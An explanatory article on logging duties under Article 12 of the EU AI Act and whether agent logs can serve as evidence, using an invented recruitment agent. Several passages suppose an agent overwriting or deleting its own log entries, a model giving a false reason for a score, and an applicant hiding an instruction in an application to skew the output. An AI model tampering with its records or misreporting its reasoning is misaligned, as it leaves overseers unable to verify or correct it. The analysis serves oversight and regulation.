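# Event logs under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, and whether they can be trusted as evidence

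## What is an event log, and who writes it?

An event log is a time-ordered record of things that happen in or around a computer system. Software writes it automatically while the system runs. For example, a web server logs the pages it sends out, and a bank logs the transfers it makes. People use these records to work out afterwards what a system did, and how far they can do this is the system's traceability. Article 12 of the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems (the classes under the Act's strictest product rules, such as recruitment software) to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", as worded on the European Commission's *Article 12* page.

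The basic vocabulary comes from computer security. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) defines an event as an "observable occurrence" in a computing asset, which can be a machine, a network or a cloud service. A log consists of entries, each of which holds the information about one event. The guide is a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, which is still working through public comments on it, according to its *Log Management* page.

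An event log records only occurrences that software observes, so it can omit important ones. A developer largely decides in advance which occurrences to record. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, concludes that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence that the recording software left out at the time.

### A recruitment agent and its log

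In an invented example, a haulage company advertises for a payroll clerk and receives 600 applications. It uses an AI recruitment agent that reads each application, scores it from 0 to 100 against the criteria for the post, and emails a rejection to everyone who scores below 50. The software firm that developed the agent and sells it under its own name is the provider. The haulage company, which uses the agent under its own authority, is the deployer.

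Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an agent as a model plus everything around it that lets it act. The model here is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email on its own, so another program, the harness, carries out such actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the harness as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results.

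The harness first sends the model its instructions and a list of tools that the model may request. The model replies with text in an agreed format that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the address for an email. The harness then runs the tool, adds the tool's output to the text so far and calls the model again. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for records of such exchanges, gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model requests a tool named get_weather with "Paris" as the argument, and the tool returns "rainy, 57°F". The request and the output have the same identifier.

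Since requests and replies all pass through the harness, it is a convenient place from which to write the log. For one applicant, number 4417, the log might contain these four entries:

| | Time | Action | Input | Output | Model version | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Read application | File of applicant 4417 | Text of the application, two pages | screener-3.2 | Harness: the whole entry |
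| 2 | 09:14:09 | Score application | Application text; criteria for the post | Score: 41. Reason: "No experience with payroll software" | screener-3.2 | Model: score and stated reason. Harness: the rest |
| 3 | 09:14:11 | Send email | Applicant's address; text of the rejection | "Accepted for sending as message 88213" | screener-3.2 | Model: text of the rejection. Harness: the tool call and the rest |
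| 4 | 09:14:14 | Deliver email | Message 88213 | "Delivered to recipient's mail server" | (none) | Company's mail server: the whole entry |

Current logging typically captures inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*. The engineering guide *Record-Keeping* recommends that developers capture the "who, what, when, and outcomes of key events".

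This kind of log is separate from the agent's technical documentation, which people at the provider write. The documentation describes how the agent works in general, including that it scores applications against the stated criteria and that its threshold is 50. That description is the same for all 600 applicants, so someone who wants to know what happened to applicant 4417 at 09:14 has to open the log.

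Live monitoring also differs from an event log, because it is an activity rather than a record. A recruiter who watches the scores as they come in can stop a rejection before it goes out, which someone who reads the log the next day cannot do. But Scarfone and Souppaya count continuous monitoring among the uses of logs, so the recruiter and a later investigator may well look at the same entries.

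### The model, the harness and the mail server

The last column of the table shows the writer of each record, which is the person or component that decides whether an entry exists and what it contains. The example has three writers, and their entries can support different claims.

The model wrote both the score and the reason in entry 2. The score is itself the event, so the entry is correct as long as the harness copied the number correctly. The reason is also generated text, but a reader will take it as an account of how the model arrived at the score. Copying the reason accurately doesn't show whether that account is true, and the harness in the example cannot check whether the missing payroll experience actually produced the score of 41.

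*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) shows how such text reaches a log. It describes a framework for language-model agents in general, many of which may fall outside Article 12. The framework removes any marked passage of reasoning from the model's answer and stores it as a separate entry. If there is no such passage, the framework leaves the answer unchanged and adds no reasoning entry. The model's output therefore determines whether the log contains a reason and how that reason is worded.

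Developers disagree about whether a log should include an agent's stated reasons. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agents, calls for recording why the agent decided to act as well as what happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) deliberately leaves out raw reasoning, on the grounds that it varies between models and versions, raises privacy and intellectual-property problems, and may be covered by a model supplier's contract that forbids customers to log it. In the recruitment case, none of the four entries directly addresses why applicant 4417 scored 41 unless the log includes the stated reason, and the model would be the only source for that explanation.

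The harness wrote most of the rest. It usually uses a wrapper, which is code that surrounds another piece of code and runs whenever that piece does. In AlSayyad and colleagues' design, the wrapper writes a "start" entry with the operation's name and a summary of its arguments, then lets the operation run. Afterward it writes either a "complete" entry with the duration and a summary of the result or an "error" entry. A harness entry is better evidence of an action than the model's own text, because the harness carried the action out.

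It still matters which moment the entry records. *Agent Flight Recorder* separates the action the model proposed, the command that ran, and the change that followed. A simpler harness might log only the proposal. Its third entry would then record a request to send a rejection, and would look the same even if the email tool then crashed.

Even a basic field such as the model version depends on the information available to the harness. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* has a field for the model that generated the response, while OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has one for the model the request was sent to. The latter also has a field for the company that supplies the model, but warns that its value reflects the recording software's "best knowledge" and may be wrong, since some platforms pass requests on to other companies'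 models. The conventions also make recording the model's input messages opt-in, so a deployer who never switched it on would have a log missing much of the input.

The mail server, a separate program, wrote entry 4, and it records deliveries whether or not the harness writes anything. As long as the agent has no administrator's rights over the server, entry 4 is an independent record, meaning that neither the system nor its harness controls its writer. The existence of such a record raises the question of whether oversight needs a second writer. But the entry contains no score, reason or model version, and a reader can connect it with applicant 4417 only because message number 88213 also appears in entry 3, which the harness wrote. Wang and colleagues find the same limitation in the research literature, where records from outside the agent's own software usually carry less context about the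 agent and somebody has to match them to its actions.

A record about an outside system can also look as if that system wrote it. The framework of AlSayyad and colleagues logs the agent's dealings with websites, databases and file systems by modifying the standard software libraries inside the agent's own process. Its entry for the rejection email would show what the agent's side sent and what reply it received, but the mail server would not have written the entry. Anthropic draws a related distinction using the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but whether it succeeded depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

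According to Wang and colleagues, most logging designs for agents sit inside the agent's runtime, framework or workflow. Fewer record activity at outside boundaries, and only a few combine the two. So in many deployments, the log would contain entries like 1 to 3 but none like entry 4.

### Integrity and completeness

Arguments about a log's reliability often concern its integrity and its completeness. A log has integrity if its entries have not changed since they were written. If a manager at the haulage company edits the 41 in entry 2 to a 31 after a complaint arrives, the log loses its integrity. A log is complete if it includes every event that should be in it. If the agent sent applicant 4417 a second email at 09:20 and the harness wrote no entry for it, the log is incomplete, even if its existing entries are unchanged.

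Ordinary agent software protects neither property especially well. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) observes that most agents keep a simple log file, which a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. Conventional operating systems offer stronger protection, such as a setting that lets programs add lines to a file but not change existing ones. A log can also be incomplete because the agent keeps acting when the logging code fails. AlSayyad and colleagues designed their framework to work this way, since few customers would accept a product that halts whenever its log has a problem.

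A log can have both properties and still mislead a reader. Suppose the model lowered the score because of a gap in the applicant's employment history and then generated the sentence about payroll software. Nobody altered entry 2 afterwards and no entry is missing, but entry 2 gives the wrong reason for the lower score.

### What an overseer sees

Six months later, applicant 4417 complains that the rejection was unfair. Someone at the haulage company or a public authority now has to check what the agent did and, if necessary, have it corrected. Using records to check, investigate and correct a system after it has acted is called post-hoc oversight. The investigator did not see the scoring. The provider may have replaced screener-3.2, and rerunning the old version might give a different answer because a language model's output can vary between runs. The investigator therefore has to rely mainly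 on the four log entries to work out what happened that morning.

Some researchers build this dependence into automated tools. *AgentAudit* (2026) is a framework for assessing how far an agent deserves trust. Each of its ten modules scores one aspect of the agent's behaviour, such as its choice of tools or its security, using only the recorded trace of the run. This design sensibly keeps the modules from disturbing the agent while it works, but it also means that an error in the trace can affect several scores at once. Agreement between the modules would then be no evidence that the trace was right.

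*TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of trust and security management for agents, endorses logs with little qualification. It says that after a bad outcome, detailed audit logs "ensure that responsibility can be determined". It also recommends storage that nobody can alter, which would protect entries from later changes but would not correct an entry that was wrong when it was written.

Relying on a log in this way assumes that the system's own behaviour does not distort what the log records about it. This is the honest-system assumption. It can fail with or without intent to deceive, for example when a harness is faulty or a model generates a false reason. The assumption was usually safe for older software, although people could still distort the log. A web server, for example, writes its entries with the same few lines of code on every request, and its ordinary work does not involve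 deciding what they should contain.

The recruitment agent differs because its model writes part of the log, and the model's choice of tools determines which events the harness has to record. If one of those tools can write files on the machine where the log is stored, the agent may also be able to change existing entries. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logging that resists tampering "by the agent systems themselves". It is unclear how much an investigator can learn about what a system did from a log that the system can influence.

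## What does Article 12 require, and what do the draft standards add?

Article 12 is a product design rule that requires high-risk AI systems to have a logging function. Other articles govern who keeps the log, who may inspect it and what happens after an incident. The current wording of most of these articles is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act that includes the July 2026 changes.

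### Article 12, paragraph by paragraph

Article 12(1) requires a high-risk AI system to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. Article 16(a) makes the provider responsible for this, and the provider complies by building a working logging function. Article 12 does not oblige the deployer to leave that function switched on. Such a duty would have to come from Article 26(1), which requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions for the recruitment agent described logging as optional, the haulage company could arguably switch it off without breaching either article.

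Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, written by the developer of a log-signing tool, interprets "automatic" in Article 12 to mean that manual documentation is not enough. It interprets "lifetime" as the period from deployment to decommissioning, not just the current release. On this reading, the recruitment agent must still be able to log events after its provider replaces screener-3.2 with a newer model.

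Paragraph 2 concerns traceability, which must be "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". To achieve it, the logging function must enable the recording of events relevant for:

- identifying situations that may lead to the system presenting a risk or to a substantial modification;
- facilitating the provider's monitoring of the system after it reaches the market;
- monitoring of the system's operation by the deployer.

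CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on AI logging, takes its definition of a system presenting a risk from EU product law. As applied to AI, the definition covers systems that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable and acceptable for their intended purpose. A substantial modification is a change after the system reaches the market that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. In the recruitment example, a sudden fall in older applicants' scores could point to a risk, and a switch to a model that the provider had never assessed could be a substantial modification.

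Paragraph 2 doesn't list any fields that a log must contain. The provider must decide which events are relevant. It also influences how much traceability is appropriate, because that depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Two providers of recruitment agents could therefore keep different logs and both comply. A score of 41 that triggers a rejection is almost certainly a relevant event. It is much less clear whether the log must include the model's stated reason, since none of the listed purposes is to explain a single decision to the person it affects.

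Paragraph 3 sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance by, for example, comparing their faces with a database. For these systems, the log must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The last field relates to Article 14(5), under which at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law may waive this check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

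Even this minimum includes input data only where the search produced a match. If a camera system fails to recognise a person who is in its database, paragraph 3 doesn't require it to log the image. An investigator who wants to know how often the system misses people would therefore depend on the provider having considered such images relevant under paragraph 2.

### Does the recruitment agent fall under Article 12?

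The Act does not mention AI agents by name, as Help Net Security points out. It classifies systems by their use. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including filtering résumés. Article 6(3) exempts systems that don't materially influence the outcome of decisions, but the recruitment agent probably could not rely on this exemption because it sends rejections without human approval.

A general-purpose agent can also become high-risk after it is sold. Suppose the haulage company bought an ordinary office assistant and used it to screen job applicants. Under Article 25(1)(c), a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider, so the haulage company would have to ensure that the assistant could log as Article 12 requires. The original developer would normally have to help with information and technical access, but Article 25(2) releases it from this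 duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The haulage company might then have to add logging to software whose workings it cannot inspect.

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions (Article 2(8)). Article 12 therefore does not cover an agent that a laboratory runs only in internal tests.

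### Who keeps the log, and for how long?

Article 13(3)(f) requires the provider's instructions for use to describe, "where relevant", the mechanisms that let deployers properly collect, store and interpret the log. Guidance on interpretation matters because an entry can be easy to misread. In the recruitment example, the harness recorded the rejection email as "Accepted for sending", which a recruiter might take to mean that the applicant had received it.

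Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their systems automatically generate, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The Act specifically mentions data protection law, which may require earlier deletion of personal data such as an applicant's employment history. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

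Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The haulage company probably controls the log if the recruitment agent runs on its own machines, and the provider probably does if it hosts the agent as an online service. A third company that supplies the language model may also hold part of the record, and neither duty clearly covers that part. Article 25(4) requires the provider and such a supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A careful provider could use this agreement to secure the supplier's records, though Article 25(4) does not mention logs.

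The six-month minimum is much shorter than the ten years for which Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation. Applicant 4417 complained six months after the rejection. By then, a company that considered the minimum period appropriate could have begun deleting the log entries, while the general description of how the agent scores applications would remain available for years. Six months may be too short for recruitment, where complaints can take a while to arrive, but the Act initially leaves that judgement to the companies that store the data.

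The retention rules also don't cover the mail server's delivery entry, the only independent record in the example. Articles 19 and 26(6) cover logs that the high-risk AI system generates, and the mail server is not part of that system. On this wording, the haulage company could delete the entry after a week and still meet its retention duty under the Act.

### From monitoring to a fine

Under Article 26(5), the haulage company must monitor the agent using the instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider. The provider needs this information for its post-market monitoring under Article 72, in which it reviews how the agent has worked in use and decides whether it must correct anything. If the company has reason to think that the agent may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the agent and alert both the provider or distributor and the market surveillance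 authority, the national body that polices products on sale.

Stricter rules apply to a serious incident. The term covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a series of discriminatory rejections might qualify. The deployer must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 17 requires the provider to have procedures for reporting such incidents under Article 73. Under Article 20(2), a provider that learns that its system presents a risk must immediately investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem, if any.

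These duties begin only once somebody notices a problem. Nobody at the haulage company watches all 600 applications go through, so a recruiter who looks for a pattern in the rejections will probably look in the log. If the relevant entries are missing, the company may never have the "reason to consider" that triggers its duty to report.

An authority that learns of a problem can ask for the log. Article 21(2) requires a provider to give a competent authority access on reasoned request, again only as far as the provider controls the log. Article 22 extends this duty to the representative that a non-EU provider must appoint. The rule for deployers is less specific. Osborne Clarke's text of Article 26(12) requires them to cooperate with authorities in any action concerning the system, which would presumably include handing over a log that only the haulage company holds. None of these articles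 gives applicant 4417 a right to see the log.

Help Net Security puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and notes that Article 99 requires penalties to be proportionate. A provider that built no logging function, or a deployer that deleted its logs after a month, would clearly be in breach. The outcome is less clear for a provider whose system kept a full six months of inaccurate entries, because none of the provisions on logs mentions accuracy.

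### Dates and the 2026 amendment

No company has to comply with these duties yet. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and Parliament and the Council made several changes before it was published in July 2024 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The main deadlines for high-risk systems were originally in August 2026 and August 2027, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before the first.

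According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* lists employment among the uses with the December 2027 date, so that date applies to the recruitment agent.

Mondaq explains that the Act will apply to operators of systems already in service by then only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date, although the position of public authorities is unclear. A recruitment agent that went into service in 2026 could therefore remain outside Article 12 as long as its design does not change significantly. Providers often replace the language model inside an existing harness, so whether that counts as a significant change could become important.

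The amendment did not change Article 12. Its wording in Osborne Clarke's text matches the copy the European Commission had online before the amendment. National Law Review also describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged.

However, a new Article 2(13) could reduce the logging duties for some products under Annex I. It allows limits on Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where existing product law protects people at least as well, and it gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify the details. Those articles include the logging function in Article 12, the provider's retention duty in Article 19 and the authorities' access under Article 21. They don't include Article 26, so deployers would still have to keep any logs such a product generated. The recruitment agent is unaffected because its high-risk status comes from Annex III.

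### How a harmonised standard would help a provider

According to Mondaq, the need for standards is one reason for the delay. Article 12 states what a log is for, and a harmonised standard is meant to supply the detail engineers need to build one. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standard, a joint technical committee prepares a draft, and the national standards bodies comment and vote. After publication, the Commission can cite the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

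The citation creates a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows the standard can expect authorities to treat its product as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have grounds to find otherwise. An annex to the standard lists those requirements. Providers do not have to use the standard, but if they don't apply it in full, Article 17(1)(e) requires them to document how they comply by other means.

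The first such citation under the AI Act came in late 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission cited EN 18286:2026, a quality management systems standard that gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Following it gives a provider no presumption of conformity with Article 12's logging requirements. Even a cited logging standard would support only a claim that the product has the required logging capabilities, and an investigator would still have to decide whether a particular entry was true.

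### The state of the two drafts

Two standards on AI logging are in preparation: ISO/IEC 24970, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and prEN 18229-1, from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one places this work within the AI Act and contains the annex needed for a presumption of conformity. The European draft lists the international standard among its normative references, so a provider may have to satisfy parts of both.

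Neither standard appears to have been published since September 2026. National bodies voted on a draft of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026, and it had reached the final draft stage by June, according to Smith. In mid-November, *Artificial intelligence*, a page by the German standards body DIN, still listed the German version as a project. The European edition is forecast for publication on 14 June 2027, according to the catalogue entry for the international draft. According to its own entry, prEN 18229-1 went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and is forecast for publication on 30 May 2027. If both forecasts hold, the provider of the recruitment agent will have about six months to adapt its product before December 2027, and the Commission will still have to cite the European standard within that time.

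Only samples of the two drafts are public. They include the definitions, the opening clauses and the tables of contents, but most of the detailed requirements are in the full texts, which readers have to buy. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) addressed the broader problem of how openly the standards bodies work.

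### ISO/IEC 24970 on who writes the log

The public part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the version the national bodies voted on, is flexible about who writes the log. It calls whatever generates, captures, formats, stores or manages log data a "logging component". The component can be inside the AI system, for example in the software that runs the model, or it can be an external service. The entries can come from the AI system, its users, other AI systems or observers outside the system's boundary. Both the harness and the mail server in the recruitment example would fit this description, but the public clauses don't require a provider to have the mail server.

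The draft is firmer about accuracy. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Under clause 6.1, logging functions "shall be designed and configured to generate logs accurately representing such events". The organisation "shall" also identify its security and privacy requirements for protecting integrity and confidentiality. But the check that log data is accurate, complete and free of tampering appears only in a list of processes that logging "can" include.

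The public clauses therefore require a provider to design for accuracy, but not to run a check that would reveal a false entry. The accuracy requirement is also hard to apply to text that a model generates, since a faithful copy of the model's stated reason would arguably satisfy it even if the reason were false.

Several other requirements would help an investigator. The technical documentation must, as applicable, justify the provider's criteria for choosing which events to log. It must also specify how the system handles failures, such as a full log memory. An investigator could use this information to tell whether the provider deliberately left out an event or the logging function missed it. Timestamps must be as precise as the type of event and its role require. The table of contents also lists a clause on monitoring the logging component for anomalies, which might help reveal that the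 component had stopped writing.

The draft's introduction acknowledges that an AI system might influence its own log. It says that the relevance of events can change after deployment, and that it is "often unclear" whether AI systems can adapt their logging practices themselves or need a human to reconfigure them. It connects this to auditability and long-term oversight. The draft also allows components of the AI system to use logs to serve the system's purpose better, so the system may at least read some of what it or its harness has recorded.

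Clause 9 covers access to logs. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association that sells related services, reports that "governance schemes" determine who can read, write or delete them. The draft defines a governance scheme as an officially adopted set of rules for managing and controlling a system. A company could sensibly adopt a scheme that denies the agent all write access to stored entries, but going by VDE's summary, the clause leaves the content of the rules to the scheme.

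### prEN 18229-1 and its clause on log protection

The European draft follows Article 12 closely. Its main clause covers what an event is, how to choose events, how to implement logging, and which events serve each purpose in Article 12(2). A separate part expands the minimum fields for remote biometric identification. The draft's definition of an event is usefully broad because it includes an expected change that does not occur. For example, if the mail server never confirmed delivery of a rejection email, the missing confirmation could count as an event.

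The draft also ties the amount of traceability to the harm that a system could do. The provider must check the hazardous situations it has identified against a table that adds specific requirements. Under the first row, if a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must ensure that logs are kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it to its source. This could be much longer than six months. A lost job opportunity may be irreversible for applicant 4417, and if so, a provider following the standard would have to plan for late complaints.

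The public sample contains only the title of clause 5.4.3, "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy". In the contents list of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), clause 5.4 on implementation and clause 5.5 on the events to log both begin on page 13. The draft's clause on log protection must therefore fit on part of that page, along with the rules on storage and retention. That is enough space for a requirement to protect logs against alteration, but hardly enough for a detailed method.

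CEN defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness", borrowing the definition from an information security standard. This is broader than the usual meaning in arguments about logs, where completeness is usually a separate property. If clause 5.4.3 requires integrity in CEN's sense, a provider would have to protect against missing and false entries as well as altered ones.

In the context of Article 12, CEN's draft standard defines traceability as being able to reconstruct how the system was functioning from its automatically generated logs. The reconstruction must be sufficient for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition thus makes the honest-system assumption, because it relies on logs generated by the system to check the system. This is reasonable for a camera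 that records when it was switched on, but an agent that had gone beyond its intended purpose might also have produced a log in which it appeared to stay within it.

### What the Act leaves open

The Act does not specify who must write the log. Articles 19 and 26(6) refer to logs "automatically generated" by the high-risk AI system, which suggests that the legislators had the system's own software in mind. The Act allows a provider to add an independent record, but a provider can also comply if the harness writes everything, including reasons that come from the model.

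Article 12 also does not require anyone to show that a log is unaltered or complete. Help Net Security acknowledges that the article does not contain the word "tamper-proof", but argues that a log has no evidentiary value if someone could silently alter it and its owner cannot show otherwise. That is too strong, because an investigator can still compare an unprotected log with other records. Help Net Security also claims that any implementation with an external signing key and a verifiable chain of entries will satisfy the aim of Article 12. The article's text does not support that claim, and signatures would not help with an event that the system never recorded.

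No provision on logs addresses whether a system may have access to its own logs, which is the most serious omission for an agent. For example, a recruitment agent with a tool for writing files could have permission to edit the folder that contains its log, and Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) would not prohibit this.

The operative words of Article 12(2) require only that the logging function "enable the recording of events". An agent whose harness records every event correctly at 09:14 has arguably met that requirement, even if the agent can delete the entries at 09:15. One could argue that such an agent still fails to comply, because the purpose of paragraph 2 is to ensure an appropriate level of traceability, and a log that the system can rewrite may not provide it. A court might well accept this argument in an extreme case, such as an agent that routinely deleted its own entries.

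### Does Article 15(5) fill the gap?

Article 15(5), the Act's main cybersecurity rule for high-risk systems, might also protect their logs. It requires a system to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. To apply this test, a provider has to consider who made the attempt and what it changed. The following cases apply the test to the recruitment agent.

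| What happened to the log | Was an unauthorised third party responsible? | Does Article 15(5) apply? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder breaks into the server and deletes the entry with the score | Yes | Uncertain: the intruder changed a record, which may not count as the system's use, outputs or performance |
| An applicant hides an instruction in an application, and the model states a false reason as a result | Yes | Probably: the applicant altered the model's output with a hostile input |
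| A manager with authorised access changes the score from 41 to 31 | No | No |
| The harness crashes and writes no entry | No | No |
| The model states a false reason without any outside interference | No | No |
| The agent uses its file-writing tool to overwrite the log on its own initiative | No | No |

A false reason could read exactly the same in the log whether or not an applicant caused it. The provider's duty under Article 15(5) depends on which happened, and the investigator may be unable to tell from the log. The provision also assumes that the threat comes from outside and that the system needs protection from it. An agent that distorts its own record is not a third party, and it may do so using permissions that the provider or deployer gave it, without exploiting a vulnerability.

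Other parts of Article 15 go somewhat further. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, and calls for technical and organisational measures. This could cover the crashed harness, and perhaps a model that states false reasons, if a court considered a false reason to be an error. Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity without mentioning third parties, so an authority could argue that a system falls short if its own model can delete the audit trail. A provider could reasonably reply that Article 15(5) describes the threat as coming from outsiders.

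Article 9 may be the better basis for a duty to protect the log. It requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and to reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. If a recruitment agent can hide discriminatory rejections by altering its log, the provider could hardly call that risk unforeseeable once similar behaviour in other agents had become public. The provider would then have to reduce the risk, for example by keeping the log where the agent cannot write to it. However, the provider carries out this assessment, and an authority later checking whether the agent altered its log may have only that log to consult.

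## Can an accurate log still fail to answer an overseer's questions?

If the four log entries for applicant 4417 are correct and unaltered, and none is missing, an investigator can establish that the agent scored the application at 41 and that a rejection went out two seconds later. But the complaint may raise other questions, such as whether a recruiter could have stopped the email or whether the company had authorised the agent to reject people for this post.

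In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a technical report published in July, Janssen (2026) tries to state exactly when a record can settle a yes-or-no question about specific events. Each question asks whether an event of a certain legal category, such as "protected personal data", stood in a certain relation to another event. The relation might be that one message derived from another, or that a permission was still valid when the agent used it. Janssen argues that a reader can answer the question from the record only if the record contains both the category and the relation.

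Suppose two mornings at the haulage company leave identical logs, but a recruiter could have stopped the rejection on only one of them. No method of reading the log can give the right answer for both mornings. Protecting the log against tampering would not help, because both logs are genuine.

Janssen claims only that the category and the relation are necessary. He writes that the criterion "buys legibility, not truthfulness", so a record could contain both and still be false. He also excludes fairness and non-discrimination, which concern patterns across many decisions. The criterion therefore applies to whether the agent had authority to reject applicant 4417, but not to whether it treats older applicants worse than younger ones.

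### Four questions that a bare log leaves open

Janssen tests the criterion on a "bare action log", which records that an action occurred, when it occurred and whether the system permitted it.

His first question is whether protected data left a controlled environment. A bare log may show that an agent sent a file, but not what kind of data it contained or whether the recipient was outside the organisation. In the recruitment example, entry 2 gives the application text as an input to the scoring step. If another company hosts the language model, the text left the haulage company's systems at that moment, but the entry doesn't record this. Janssen would label both the data and the channel. These labels add two categories but no separate relation, so the example fits his criterion only if crossing a boundary counts as a relation.

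A list of completed actions doesn't show whether a human could have intervened. That depends on whether someone had both the authority and the time to override the agent at the moment of decision.

The third question is whether an information barrier held, meaning that nothing from a restricted source reached people not allowed to have it. A log of separate actions does not show whether information passed from one action to another.

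The last question is whether an agent's delegated authority was valid when the agent used it. It was valid only if somebody had granted it, it covered the action, and nobody had since withdrawn it. If the company's HR manager withdrew the agent's permission to send rejections at 09:10, the entry for the email at 09:14 would look the same as if the permission were still in force. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a similar gap in the records of existing agents, where a tool history may show that a message went out but not which request authorised the recipient.

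Adding the right category can also be difficult. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) proposes standard labels for agent traces. It notes that a customer's reply to an agent may supply a value, make a choice or authorise a change, and that the trace often doesn't show which. The scheme therefore uses one label for all three, and the paper warns that this label cannot establish that the customer authorised anything.

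### Two agents and an information barrier

Janssen illustrates the third question with two agents in the same organisation. The organisation permits Agent A to read a "deal room" that holds confidential, market-sensitive information, and permits Agent B to send messages to a trading desk. A breach occurs only if something A read ends up in a message B sends.

Suppose the log shows A opening a file about a planned takeover at 10:00 and B writing to the desk about the same company at 10:05. B may have used A's information, or it may have summarised a newspaper article. The log would be the same in either case. A control that checks one action at a time would approve both actions.

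One remedy is taint tracking, in which software marks whatever A reads in the deal room as restricted, copies the mark to anything derived from it, and logs any mark on the messages B sends. An investigator could then, in principle, answer the question from a single log. A stricter definition of the barrier, called noninterference, requires B's messages to be the same whatever the deal room contains. Checking this means comparing the run with other possible runs, so an investigator can't do it from the log of one run without also knowing how the system works.

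Janssen acknowledges that taint tracking misses information that passes through a model's internal state, a summary that loses its source, or a person who copies from one screen to another. These limits matter for language model agents, which often summarise text. The organisation could mark everything A writes after visiting the deal room as restricted, but that would block many harmless messages.

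Janssen has designed an experiment to test the criterion. Three panels of practitioners in fields such as auditing and data protection would receive the same cases, with a different type of record for each panel:

- the action log alone;
- the action log and a graph of which data derived from which;
- a record that contains both the relations and the legal categories.

For each question, participants would answer "yes", "no" or "cannot determine". If the panel with the plain log answered relational questions as well as the panel with the fullest record, Janssen would accept that his criterion was false or trivial. His July report contains no results, and he had not yet recruited participants.

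The case for the criterion therefore rests on logic. It is sound but nearly true by definition, since nobody can learn a fact from a record that neither contains nor implies it. The criterion's practical value depends on how often real logs lack these facts and whether investigators can find them elsewhere, for example in the HR manager's emails.

### Could a recruiter have stopped the rejection?

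An overseer can learn more from the recruitment log than Janssen's account of bare logs would suggest. The timestamps show that the rejection went out two seconds after the score. Nobody can read a two-page application and cancel an email in that time, so no recruiter had a realistic chance to review the score first. Janssen could fairly reply that timestamps are a relation and that the text of the email supplies its category. But that reply makes the criterion hard to refute, because any log that settles a question could count as containing what the criterion requires.

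Showing that a recruiter could have stopped the email takes more evidence. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe a process in which software scores and ranks applicants but HR staff make the final decision. Suppose the haulage company moved towards that design and held every rejection until 17:00 so that a recruiter could review it. The following entries would then help an investigator:

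| Time | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:09 | Harness drafts the rejection and holds it until 17:00 | Somebody had time to act |
| 09:14:10 | Review system notifies the recruiter on duty | A particular person had notice of the rejection |
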